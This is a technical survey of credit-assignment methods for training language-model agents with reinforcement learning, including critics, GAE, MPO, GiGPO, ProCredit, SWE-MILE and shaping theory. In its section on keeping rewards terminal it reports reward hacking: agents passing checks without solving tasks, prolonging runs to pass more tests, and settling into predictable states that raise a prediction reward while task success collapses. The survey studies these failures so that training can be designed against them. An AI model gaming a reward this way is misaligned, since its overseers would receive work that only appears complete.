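The advantage of an action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's choices, so the advantages at any history average to zero. With γ = 1 and a grade of 0 or 1, V and Q are probabilities of passing the verifier.

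In the example of the bug with two possible causes, an agent that inspects half the time and otherwise applies *patch A* without inspecting has V(s_0) = 0.8. The action-values of *inspect* and *patch A* are 1 and 0.6, so their advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. This agent always submits after applying a patch, so *submit* has an advantage of zero even when the patch is wrong.

An action's value also depends on what the agent does next. If the agent applied *patch A* regardless of what the inspection revealed, *inspect* would have an action-value of 0.6 and an advantage of zero. Estimates of Q therefore go out of date as training changes the policy.

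### Training a critic on final grades

A critic for a language-model agent is usually another language model. Zainullina and colleagues replaced the model's layer that produces token probabilities with one that produces a single number. They added a special token after each of the agent's turns and read the critic's estimate of Q there. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and a target.

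The Monte Carlo target is the run's actual return-to-go. At γ = 1, this is the final grade, so every step of a run has the same target. Each target is 0 or 1, but the critic learns a probability because predicting the mean target minimizes the average squared error.

The temporal-difference (TD) target is r_t + γV(s_{t+1}), which uses the critic's prediction at the next step. Only the last step's target uses the grade directly. In the bug example, the Monte Carlo targets for s_0 have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the critic is already accurate at later steps, the TD targets are 1 after an inspection and 0.6 after a blind patch, with a variance of 0.04. But a new critic's predictions are arbitrary, and TD targets pass its errors back to earlier steps.

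A setting λ between 0 and 1 mixes the two targets:

G_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λ)V(s_{t+1}) + λG_{t+1}]

TD(λ) gives the Monte Carlo target at λ = 1 and the one-step TD target at λ = 0. At γ = 1, the final grade has a weight of λ^(T−t−1) in the target for step t, and the critic's predictions at later steps make up the rest.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) uses the same mixture to train the policy. It starts from the TD error, the change in the critic's estimate after one step:

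δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), with V(s_T) = 0

The advantage estimate is a weighted sum of this error and the later ones, which works out to G_t − V(s_t):

Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The table gives the estimate for a blind *patch A* in the bug example, with γ = 1 and an accurate critic.

| Outcome of the blind patch | δ at *patch A* | δ at *submit* | Â of *patch A*, λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 |
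|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes (60%) | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Fails (40%) | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

Each of the last three columns averages −0.2, the true advantage. With λ = 1, a lucky guess still receives positive credit, while with λ = 0 the estimate is correct in every run. But if the critic is inaccurate, a low λ replaces the noise of individual outcomes with the critic's systematic errors.

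### Steps counted in tokens or turns

The effect of λ depends on whether each step is a token or a turn. PPO usually treats every token as an action. With λ = 0.95, the weight of the final grade falls to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, over 100 tokens. If λ applies once per turn instead, the weight falls to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, over ten turns. If λ applies to tokens and each of those ten turns has 100 tokens, the grade has almost no direct effect on the first turn, and training there depends on the critic alone.

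*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes a method, MPO, that counts in turns and then adjusts the credit of individual tokens:

1. The program adds up the TD errors of all the tokens in a turn. The critic's predictions inside the turn cancel, which leaves the change in value from the start of one turn to the start of the next, plus any reward.
2. It applies GAE to these sums with λ = 0.8, so credit fades once per turn.
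3. It calculates a second estimate from the tokens within each turn, with λ = 0.95, and shifts it so that its average is zero. Adding this to the turn's advantage gives some tokens more credit than others without changing the turn's average.

MPO also multiplies the probability ratios of all tokens in a turn to get one ratio for the whole turn, and uses that ratio for clipping.

In 2,048 runs of a search agent, each about eight turns long, differences between the averages of the turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variance in the critic's predictions within a run. Yet changes at the boundaries between turns, where new information arrived, accounted for only 9.2% of the total squared change from one token to the next, because many small changes within turns added up. All the runs came from a single training run, and the figures describe the critic's predictions, which may differ from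 the true chances of success.

Critic errors inside a turn can make training favor the worse choice. In an example from the paper, the first of four tokens determines whether the reward is 0.55 or 0.45. The critic is right at the start and end of the turn but off by 0.2 in between. Applying λ = 0.8 to each token gives the better choice an advantage of −0.048 instead of +0.05. The turn-level estimate avoids this because the predictions inside the turn cancel.

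The next table gives success rates for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three sets of questions that the agent answers by searching.

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 39.3% | 33.9% | 8.5% |
| PPO | 40.9% | 31.7% | 7.2% |
| MPO without token adjustments | 41.8% | 34.2% | 7.9% |
| MPO with a ratio for each token | 45.7% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
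| MPO | 48.1% | 39.5% | 9.9% |

Counting in turns without the token adjustments beat PPO by only 0.7 to 2.5 points, and the adjustments added another 2 to 6. On Automation Bench, which checks the final state after an office task, GRPO reached 4.3%, PPO 11.7% and MPO 13.3%, so having a critic mattered much more there than the choice between PPO and MPO. Results were similar with a 30-billion-parameter model. The ablations used one training run per setting, and the scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

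### Accurate averages and poor rankings

A critic can predict success well overall and still rank actions at the same history poorly. Suppose the true probability of success varies between histories with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance of the errors is only 11% of the variance in the true probabilities, so the critic looks accurate. But if two actions at the same history lead to success with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.58, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the critic ranks the two correctly only 61% of the time.

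*From Outcomes to Steps* reports a test of this on PPO critics in WebShop and in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The researchers took a history, sampled several possible next actions and ran each to the end of the episode several times. They then compared the critic's ranking of each pair of actions with the ranking by average return. The critic did better than chance close to the end of an episode, but its accuracy fell towards chance further from the end. Accuracy also fluctuated during training instead of improving steadily.

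Part of this decline may come from noise in the reference ranking. With ten continuations per action, an estimated 60% chance of success has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so even a perfect critic's ranking would often differ from the reference when two actions are nearly equal. Early actions may well be closer in value than late ones, since the agent still has time to recover from a poor choice.

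The proposed remedy, SCALE, gives the critic a second output that predicts whether the task will succeed. The change in this prediction after each action provides additional credit. SCALE reduces the weight of this credit when the predictions are unreliable and ignores it if they are no better than always predicting the average success rate.

With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average success rose from 26.7% with PPO to 49.1% with SCALE on AppWorld, and from 36.3% to 51.8% on BFCL-v4, a function-calling test. When the second output was trained but not used for credit, the scores were 44.0% and 46.3%, so much of the gain came from the extra prediction task. Removing the second output gave 39.9% and 43.3%. That version should be close to ordinary PPO, yet it scored far above the PPO baseline, so some of the improvement may have another source.

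With a single 0-or-1 reward and γ = 1, V is already the probability of success, so the second output learns to predict the same quantity, although its different loss function may still help. SCALE is easier to justify if the reward includes partial scores or γ is below 1.

### Critics with hidden information

The critic is needed only in training, so developers can give it information that the agent won't have, such as the true state of a simulator or the developers' fix for a bug. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2022) proves that a critic that receives only the environment state is biased in general, while one that receives both the state and the agent's history is not.

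The state alone is not enough to predict success, because the agent acts on its history. Suppose the bug-fixing agent can also list the files. Half the time it inspects, lists the files and patches the cause it found. Otherwise it only lists the files and applies *patch A*. After the listing, the environment state is the same whether or not the agent inspected. If the cause is B, the agent will succeed only if it inspected, so a state-only critic learns the average, 0.5. If the cause is A, the agent succeeds either way and the critic learns 1.

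The critic's average prediction over the causes is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 for both courses of action. The true values are 1 with the inspection and 0.6 without it, so this critic gives the inspection no credit.

A state-only critic causes bias only when its prediction replaces later rewards, as in TD targets or GAE with λ below 1. Using the prediction only as a baseline, subtracted from the actual return, causes no bias because, given the history, the agent's choice doesn't depend on the hidden state.

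With both inputs, the critic can also remove noise. In the original example, the value of the first history is 1 if the cause is A and 0.5 if it is B. Choosing *patch A* blindly then has an advantage of 0 under cause A and −0.5 under cause B, which averages to the correct −0.2. GRPO gets a similar benefit without a critic, because it computes its baseline from runs on the same bug.

### Comparing steps across runs

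Group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO) estimates the value of individual steps without training a critic. It collects several runs at the same task, groups the steps at which the agent received exactly the same observation, and compares their returns-to-go:

step advantage = (R_t − group mean) / (group standard deviation + δ)

where δ is again a tiny constant. GiGPO adds this to the advantage of the whole run.

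Under partial observability, an agent can receive the same observation in different situations. In the earlier group of ten runs on the bug task, five agents inspected first and five patched A blindly, but all ten read "file updated" before submitting. GiGPO therefore groups the ten submissions together. At γ = 1, submitting receives an average advantage of +0.5 after an inspection and −0.5 without one, although its true advantage is zero in both cases. The difference comes from the earlier decision to inspect.

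*SHADOW* (Liu, Lu and Yang, 2026) describes a similar case in WebShop. Seven of eight runs bought the right product, and the eighth differed only in a wrong choice on its third action. GiGPO penalized every action in the failed run, including the first two, which were the same as in the successful runs.

SHADOW separates two steps with the same observation if the agent had different actions available, or if the same action led to different rewards or to situations already known to differ. It carries these distinctions backward through the runs until no new ones appear. Steps reached by identical sequences of actions receive extra weight in each other's averages, which GAE then uses as values. In the WebShop case, the method put most of the blame on the third action.

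In ALFWorld, SHADOW raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 96.1%, from 86.7% with GiGPO. Without separating unlike situations, the rate was 89.8%, the largest drop from removing any one component. The method assumes that the environment is deterministic. With flaky tests, two identical situations could receive different grades by chance, and SHADOW would treat them as different situations.

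Exact matching also misses similar situations described in different words. A step with no match forms a group of its own and gets a step advantage of zero. *BIPACE* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that such single-step groups made up 34.2% of GiGPO's groups early in training on ALFWorld and 20.7% late in training. Its method instead groups steps for which the language model has similar internal activations after reading the prompt, and the shares fell to 17.3% early and 14.1% late. Since the prompt includes some of the history, the activations can in principle also distinguish situations that look alike.

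BiPACE then estimates Q and V separately. Within a group, V is the average return of all steps, and Q is the average return of the steps with the same action. For the first action in the ten runs above, V is 0.8, while Q is 1 for *inspect* and 0.6 for *patch A*. The advantages are therefore +0.2 and −0.2, so even the blind patches that happened to succeed get −0.2. As in GiGPO, BiPACE adds this to the advantage of the whole run, which still favors lucky runs. If no other step in the group has the same action, BiPACE compares the step's return with the average return of the other steps.

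| Task and model size | GiGPO | BiPACE |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 90.8% | 97.1% |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 67.4% | 71.9% |
| WebShop, 7B | 75.2% | 79.7% |
| TextCraft, 1.5B | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| TextCraft, 7B | 87.0% | 91.1% |

TextCraft is a text game in which the player crafts objects from a list of recipes. On ALFWorld with the larger model, the new grouping contributed about two points of the gain, and the separate estimate of Q contributed about four. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activations with a simple measure of text similarity, the success rate was still 95.4%. The extra computation took 11.3% of each training step.

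These environments have short observations and few sensible actions. In software repair, two runs rarely produce the same output after the first few commands, so exact matching would leave most steps without a comparison. Looser matching may find more matches, but none of these experiments tested it on code.

### Choosing actions and finished runs

A critic can also help an agent that has finished training. Zainullina and colleagues tested two forms of search that never return to an earlier state and so work in environments that nobody can save and restore:

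- **One-step lookahead.** As in their test of different values of γ, the agent proposes K actions at each turn and carries out the one with the highest predicted Q.
- **Trajectory selection.** The agent completes N separate runs and submits the result of the run whose last action has the highest predicted Q.

Lookahead requires extra output tokens but no extra commands. In long runs, most of the computation goes to processing the history, so the extra tokens add a modest amount. Selection requires N complete runs, although they can run in parallel.

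To produce training data, an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B attempted 6,500 issues from 2,500 Python repositories, and tests graded each attempt. The researchers fine-tuned the agent on some of its successes and repeated the cycle, which produced 80,000 graded runs. They then trained a LLaMA3.1-70B critic on both successes and failures. Because Q depends on the policy, the critic's prompt included the version of the agent that had produced each run. Targets with λ = 0.7 gave better results in lookahead than Monte Carlo or one-step TD targets.

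The table shows success rates on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers restarted runs that ended without a submission.

| Method | Qwen-based agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Lookahead, K = 4 | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Selection from 5 runs | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Selection from 10 runs | 37.6% | not tested |
| Lookahead and selection from 5 runs | 40.0% | 40.0% |
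| Lookahead and selection from 10 runs | 44.1% | not tested |

Without restarts, the Qwen-based agent improved from 16.2% to 41.7%. On the full benchmark, it reached 40.8% with K = 8 and N = 15, the best result at the time for a system with open weights. The critic also helped GPT-4o, a policy whose runs it had never trained on.

At least one of five runs by the Qwen-based agent succeeded on 41.8% of the problems. Choosing one of the five at random would give a success rate of 22.8%. Choosing with the critic gave 32.3%, half the gain that perfect selection would give.

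Lookahead can help only if the critic ranks actions better than chance, so the gain of almost ten points implies that this critic did. The critic's size may partly explain the contrast with the PPO critics in *From Outcomes to Steps*. Without restarts, lookahead raised the success rate from 16.2% to 26.8% with the 70-billion-parameter critic, but only to 21.0% and 20.2% with critics of 8 and 7 billion parameters. A Qwen critic with 72 billion parameters reached 22.8%. The researchers tuned the training settings only for the largest LLaMA model, so the comparison favors that model. Training on fewer runs also tended to lower the success rate.

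Choosing the highest of several predictions also selects for overestimates. If four actions all have a true value of 0.3 and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest prediction averages about 0.40, or about 0.44 with eight actions. In the experiments, lookahead raised the critic's predictions for failed runs, and the success rate stopped improving at K = 8. Zainullina and colleagues suggest retraining the critic on the misleading runs that search finds.

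The stated justification for trajectory selection is that the value of the last action equals the reward, Q(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) = r_{T−1}. With hidden tests, this holds only in expectation, because the same transcript can receive either grade. If one run applied *patch A* and another applied *patch B*, both without inspecting the bug, even a perfect critic selects *patch A* and is right only 60% of the time. If a third run inspected the bug first, its submission has a value of 1 and the critic selects it, so selection is more reliable when agents check their work.

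### Stopping a run early

Stopping a run that is very likely to fail saves computation. The simplest rule is to stop whenever the critic's score falls below a threshold, but each check is another chance to stop a run that would have succeeded. If each of 30 independent checks has a 2% chance of making this mistake, about 45% of the runs that would have succeeded will end early.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, give a rule that limits the total rate of such false alarms. It works with scores from any critic or judge model and needs a set of finished runs with known outcomes. At each step t, it calculates how much more typical the scores so far are of failed runs than of successful ones:

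M_t = p(scores up to t | failure) / p(scores up to t | success)

By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the current odds of failure multiplied by the original odds of success. If 60% of runs succeed overall and the scores so far imply a 20% chance of success, M_t = (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 6. A simple classifier trained on some of the finished runs estimates the current chance of success at each step.

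The rule stops a run when M_t exceeds a threshold. If the ratio were known exactly, a threshold of 1/α (20 for a 5% rate) would keep the false-alarm rate over the whole run at or below α. Since the ratio is an estimate, the method sets the threshold from data. It takes the highest M_t that each successful run in a separate set reached, and chooses a threshold that few of these peaks exceed. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, the method needs at least 59 successful runs, and with fewer it never stops a run.

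Sadhuka and colleagues tested the rule on six datasets with three agents. It controlled false alarms better than thresholds on the raw scores and detected more failures. On one dataset, the agent kept 90% of its original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. A user who needs every possible success would not accept the lost accuracy for such a modest saving, but someone with a fixed budget could use the saved tokens for further attempts.

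The guarantee applies to new runs like those in the calibration data, but each reinforcement learning update changes the agent, so the threshold would need regular recalibration. The limit on false alarms is also an average over all successful runs. Successful runs on hard tasks may look unpromising for longer, so false alarms could occur mostly on the tasks where successes are rarest and most useful for training.

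## Running the verifier along the way

A critic can only estimate whether an unfinished run will succeed, but in many tasks the training program could also measure progress directly. For example, the tests that grade a finished code repair can also run on a partial one. Developers make the reward in such a task terminal by choosing to run the verifier only once, at the end.

Other tasks can be graded only at the end. For example, an agent that searches the web and gives one answer produces nothing to grade until it answers. Grading before the end requires access to the environment state, checks that work at any turn, and enough computing time to repeat them.

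Verifiers can provide more than one pass or fail in several ways:

| Design | When the verifier runs | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit at the end | Once | Each check that the final state passes |
| Checks after each turn | After every turn that might matter | A change in the checks passed |
| Verification of single actions | At every turn | An action that is among the best available |

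The bug with two possible causes has only one test, so partial credit changes nothing. If the test also runs after each turn, a correct patch earns its reward when the agent applies it, one turn before submission. *Inspect* still has an immediate reward of 0, because it changes no code. To reward it directly, a verifier would have to judge the action itself.

### Potential-based shaping

Rewards for progress can backfire. If an agent earned a reward whenever a failing test began to pass, it could break and repair the same test over and over. Potential-based shaping prevents this. Developers choose a function Φ, called the potential, that gives each environment state a number, such as the share of tests passed. The extra reward for action a_t is

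f_t = γΦ(z_{t+1}) − Φ(z_t)

At γ = 1, breaking a test costs exactly as much as repairing it earns. Over a whole run the extra rewards telescope, which means that all the intermediate terms cancel:

[Φ(z_1) − Φ(z_0)] + [Φ(z_2) − Φ(z_1)] + … + [Φ(z_T) − Φ(z_{T-1})] = Φ(z_T) − Φ(z_0)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping rewards leave the optimal policies unchanged. Ma and colleagues point out in their ProCredit work that the theorem requires the potential to be zero at terminal states. The shaping rewards then sum to −Φ(z_0), which no action can affect, so they shift every policy's expected return by the same amount.

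Under this condition, the reward for the last action subtracts all the progress credited earlier. The return-to-go from step t becomes r_{T-1} − Φ(z_t), the grade minus a number that does not depend on a_t. The potential therefore acts as a baseline, which can reduce noise. It cannot distinguish one failed run from another, because every failed run at a task has the same total reward.

### ProCredit

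Ma and colleagues wanted failed runs to count, so ProCredit keeps the potential at the end. It works as follows:

1. After each turn, the training program reruns the task's acceptance checks and records the fraction that pass, Φ. It uses only checks that fail at the start, so Φ begins at 0.
2. The reward for the turn is the change in Φ multiplied by c = 0.5.
3. The score of a run is its final grade plus all its progress rewards. The program compares scores within a group as in GRPO, which gives each run an advantage.
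4. The return of a turn is the final grade plus the progress rewards from that turn onward, without a discount. The program subtracts the average return of all turns in all runs at the task.
5. Each turn's advantage is the sum of the results of steps 3 and 4.

The agent never receives the results of these checks. A successful run always scores at least 1 more than a failed run at the same task. If some policy can succeed every time, the policies with the highest expected score are also those with the highest success rate. AppWorld meets this condition, since it is deterministic and has a reference solution for every task.

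Where success is uncertain, the agent may give up some successes for partial progress. For example, a policy that succeeds half the time and otherwise passes no checks averages 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. A policy that succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise passes two of three checks averages 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.333 = 0.8, so training would favor it even though it succeeds less often.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the method with a request to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and disable the Gym and Work alarms. Each of the three changes has its own check.

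| Run | Turns | Checks passed | Score | Advantage of each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Read the list, declare completion | 0 of 3 | 0 | −1.44, −1.44 |
| B | Read the list, move the alarm, disable Gym, declare completion | 2 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.69, −0.69, −0.85, −1.02 |
| C | Read the list, move the alarm, disable Gym, disable Work, declare completion | 3 of 3 | 1.5 | 1.96, 1.96, 1.80, 1.63, 1.46 |

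GRPO would give runs A and B the same negative advantage. ProCredit scores B higher than A and, within B, gives the lowest value to the mistaken declaration of completion. Reading the list changed nothing, but all the run's progress came after it, so it gets as much credit as moving the alarm. The same first action has a much lower advantage in run A, so credit for a single action is still noisy.

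The next table gives the percentage of AppWorld tasks completed. The harder test set includes apps that did not appear in training.

| Method | Standard, 4B | Standard, 9B | Standard, 35B | Harder, 4B | Harder, 9B | Harder, 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 46.5 | 60.8 | 66.7 |
| Best method using only the final grade | 67.5 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 49.1 | 63.1 | 66.7 |
| GRPO with progress added to the run's total | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 47.8 | 62.2 | 65.1 |
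| ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 53.0 | 63.9 | 68.1 |

ProCredit's lead on the standard set shrinks from four points at 4B to almost nothing at 35B. Larger models fail less often, so partial progress adds less information. Even the lead at 4B is uncertain, because DAPO, the closest competitor, had a standard deviation of 5.6 points across its three training runs.

The third row is a control that uses the same scores as ProCredit but gives every turn in a run the same advantage. It did not consistently improve on GRPO, so the benefit seems to come from crediting progress to particular turns. But when Ma and colleagues went further and spread each turn's reward over its tokens, the 4B model scored 63.2%, below GRPO.

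ProCredit also gives a signal in some groups where every run fails. The runs differed measurably in progress in 54.9% of these groups for the 4B model and 38.6% for the 9B model.

### Partial credit at the end

T1, Tencent's command-line agent, receives its partial credit in one payment at the end of the run. Yang and colleagues call this a dense process reward, but it is dense only in the number of possible values. The reward is

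r = P / 20

where P is the number of assertions (individual conditions in the tests) that pass. They chose 20 because about nine tenths of the training tasks have no more assertions than that. The median task has four.

They count the assertions passed rather than the fraction passed because they gave harder tasks more assertions. Passing 10 of 20 earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1. A complete solution to a median task therefore earns only 0.2. The last assertion is worth no more than any other, whereas ProCredit adds a full point for complete success.

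T1's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. The gain was largest on medium-difficulty tasks, where success rose from 58% to 78%. On hard tasks, where partial credit should matter most, success rose from 30% to 33%.

The reward alone was not enough to match PPO's score. Yang and colleagues also tried GRPO with the same tasks and reward, and it scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps, while PPO had reached 56.2% by step 10. T1 relies on its critic to estimate which turns contributed to the final score.

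### Tests and relevant files during a repair

SWE-MILE, the method by Cui and colleagues that tests code in a second environment while the agent works, uses a potential with two parts:

Φ = 0.05 × navigation + 0.2 × verification

Navigation measures how many of the relevant files the agent has found. A file counts as 0.2 once its path appears in search results and as 1 once the agent has seen its contents. The list of relevant files comes from the task data or the developers' fix. Verification is the share of target tests now passing, minus a penalty if the agent has broken any working tests. The penalty is 0.1 plus 0.5 times the share of working tests broken.

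Unlike ProCredit, SWE-MILE gives an immediate reward for finding information. Suppose a bug has one relevant file and two target tests. Opening the file earns 0.05, and an edit that makes one of the tests pass earns 0.1. If that edit also breaks one of 50 working tests, it loses 0.022.

The program also credits each turn with a fifth of the discounted potential changes that follow it. It adds this credit and a penalty for badly formatted output to an advantage based on the final grade. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B, with four attempts per task.

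| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Turns on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 30.8% | 79.6 |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 33.9% | 113.5 |
| SWE-MILE without either potential | 59.4% | 34.7% | 115.5 |
| SWE-MILE without verification | 60.7% | 35.8% | 96.4 |
| SWE-MILE without navigation | 62.0% | 38.0% | 87.3 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 |

In the third row, which is the fairest comparison, the potentials added between four and five points. Test results contributed more than file discovery. The trained agent also needed about 30% fewer turns. One reason may be that when a run reached a turn or context limit with correct code, its grade was reduced more the longer the agent had continued after completing the repair. Larger weights on the potentials lowered the success rate, perhaps because they discouraged exploration.

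### Judging single actions

*Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an oracle, a program that can solve the task, to score every action. An action earns +1 if the oracle rates it as one of the best available, 0 if it is legal but not one of the best, and −1 if it is illegal or unreadable. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the oracle searches for the shortest solutions. In Sudoku, it uses the solution and the current constraints. In Minesweeper, it calculates the probability of a mine in each cell.

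The Minesweeper oracle uses only what the player can see. Under partial observability, an oracle that knows more than the agent can reward the wrong actions. In the bug example, an oracle that knew the cause would choose the right patch at once and give *inspect* a reward of 0. Choosing *patch A* without inspecting would get an average reward of 0.6, so training on these immediate rewards would teach the agent to guess. An oracle with only the agent's information would choose *inspect*.

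At each step of training, the model proposes four actions. The program compares their rewards and carries out one with the highest reward. Training ignores later rewards, which amounts to γ = 0, so any planning ahead has to come from the oracle. The table gives success rates for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Method | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
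| GRPO | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
| Verifiable Process Rewards | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| The oracle itself | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |

The differences are large, but the methods did not use equal amounts of computation. Carrying out the best of four actions also leads the model into better situations than it would reach alone. A version without the groups of four scored 22.6% on Sokoban. When Yuan and colleagues swapped the +1 and 0 labels for 20% of legal actions, the full method's score fell to 14.6%.

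For customer-service tasks, which have no exact solver, Yuan and colleagues used a stronger language model as the oracle. Their method succeeded on 46.4% of unseen airline tasks and 55.3% of retail tasks, compared with 34.8% and 43.4% for GRPO. The method is close to imitation, since an action better than the oracle's may earn no reward, but they did not compare it with direct imitation. They also do not claim that their rewards preserve the optimal policy in general.

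### Reasons to keep the reward terminal

Useful intermediate checks may not exist. With only one or two checks, or if all of them pass on the final turn, ProCredit adds little or nothing to a comparison of whole runs. Developers can write tasks with more checks, as they did for T1, but not every goal divides into parts. Checks can also be slow. When Cui and colleagues trained agents to write whole repositories, running the tests once took about 309 seconds, while a turn took about 12 seconds. They used four parallel test environments for each run of the agent.

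Checks may also penalize necessary detours, such as reorganizing code in a way that breaks most of the tests for a while. In ProCredit, the breakage does not affect the return of the turn that began the work, because that return depends only on progress before the turn and at the end. In SWE-MILE, however, an edit that breaks 80% of the working tests receives −0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1 ≈ −0.088 if the agent repairs them five turns later. The final grade usually outweighs this penalty in a successful run, where the grade's advantage is about 0.53 if half of 16 runs succeed.

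An agent may learn to satisfy checks without solving the task. Each check gives it another chance at the false passes described earlier, and it may work on easy checks instead of hard ones. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues found that agents kept prolonging their runs to pass more tests. Run length did not grow out of control when the larger T1 was trained, but T1 averaged 94.4 turns in one evaluation, up from 31.5 before reinforcement learning. A large bonus for complete success reduces the incentive to collect easy checks but does not remove it, as the ProCredit example showed.

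The most serious failures come from rewards based on the model's own predictions. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents to predict features of their next observation, such as their location, and rewarded increases in accuracy. In ALFWorld, the household simulation, these rewards could add at most 0.1 to an episode's return, while completing the task added 10. Yet all eleven runs that kept this reward with GRPO's usual normalization collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents learned to stay in predictable situations, so prediction accuracy approached 100% and task success fell to about zero.

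The cause was the division by the standard deviation. If every run in a group fails, the only differences come from the small extra rewards and penalties. Let s_i be the gain in accuracy in run i, s̄ its mean, σ_s its standard deviation and λ the weight of the extra reward. If the accuracy gains dominate these differences, the advantage is

λ(s_i − s̄) / (λσ_s) = (s_i − s̄) / σ_s

Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight. In a group of two, a reward difference of 0.01 gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as a success and a failure would. Wang tried weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and success ended at 1% or less each time. Without the division, performance returned to the level of ordinary training but no higher. The shaping theorem does not rule out this failure, because it does not cover a potential that depends on the policy's own predictions.

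Ma and colleagues reply that an agent can raise ProCredit's potential only by changing the environment. That difference is important, but step 3 of ProCredit also divides by the standard deviation. If every run fails, this division cancels the weight c here too, and passing one easy check can produce a full-sized advantage. ProCredit did not collapse in its experiments, presumably because passing a check was usually real progress. SWE-MILE avoids the problem by not dividing by the standard deviation.

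### How much more frequent feedback can help

Theoretical results depend on the kind of feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide each episode into m equal segments and give the learner one piece of feedback after each. They assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent can always see which one it is in, and that the goal is to maximize the sum of step rewards.

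If the feedback is a random yes or no whose probability depends on the segment's total reward, more segments help greatly. The regret contains a factor of about

exp(T · r_max / (2m))

where r_max is the largest possible size of a step reward. For 100 steps and r_max = 0.5, this factor is about 7 × 10¹⁰ with one segment and 12 with ten. The reason is that a long segment can have such a high or low total that the answer is almost always the same, and then it does not distinguish good actions from slightly worse ones. Du and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential dependence.

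Dividing an episode into more segments hardly helps if the feedback is each segment's total reward. The learner receives more numbers, but each covers fewer steps, and the two effects nearly cancel when the aim is to estimate the value of whole episodes.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach a similar conclusion for learning from recorded episodes. From totals alone, a learner can estimate step rewards by least squares. The resulting error in a policy's estimated return is at most of order

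T^{3/2} · √(C · log|𝓕| / n)

where n is the number of episodes and |𝓕| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, which must include the true one. C measures coverage: the largest ratio between how often the new policy and the recorded policy take any given action in a given state. Totals are therefore no harder to learn from than step rewards, apart from factors that grow as a power of T.

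For language-model agents, the difficulty is that C can be very large. Suppose the recorded agent chooses correctly 80% of the time and the new one always does. If earlier choices do not affect which states the agent visits, C is 1/0.8 = 1.25. If states are whole histories, C after 30 turns is 1/0.8³⁰, or about 800. If the recorded agent chose correctly only 50% of the time, C after 30 turns would be about a billion.

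Chen and colleagues' guarantee for agents that collect their own data also depends on coverage. Without coverage, feedback at each step can be exponentially better than feedback only at the end, as in their two-step problem described earlier. They give a simpler and more efficient algorithm for deterministic environments.

Jia and colleagues also show that any policy's advantage function can safely serve as a step reward, while its action-value function Q can mislead training. At γ = 1, the advantage is on average the reward plus the change in V, which is potential-based shaping with V as the potential. Adding up Q over the steps instead counts the same expected success many times, so an agent with a correct patch could collect a reward of almost 1 for every extra turn it took before submitting.

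They suggest that, in practice, gaps between final and step-by-step feedback come mostly from the algorithms. The ProCredit control is consistent with this, although AppWorld does not meet their assumptions. Both versions had the same information about progress, but plain GRPO has no way to divide a run's total among its turns.

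## Is it still a sequential problem?

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context, makes a single choice among options (called "arms", after the levers of slot machines) and receives a reward. Training an agent with GRPO looks similar. The agent receives a task and produces a run, a verifier grades the run, and the update gives every action in it the same credit. One could therefore object that the agent is really making a one-step choice between runs, and that the POMDP's hidden states, histories and returns-to-go are unnecessary.

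### The bandit argument

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, make the argument about models that answer a question in one output. They begin with the formulation in DeepSeek's R1 paper, where every token is an action, and draw on four of its features:

- a state is the question plus the tokens the model has written so far;
- transitions are deterministic, since each one only appends the chosen token;
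- the only reward is the verifier's grade at the end;
- training gives every token in an answer the same credit.

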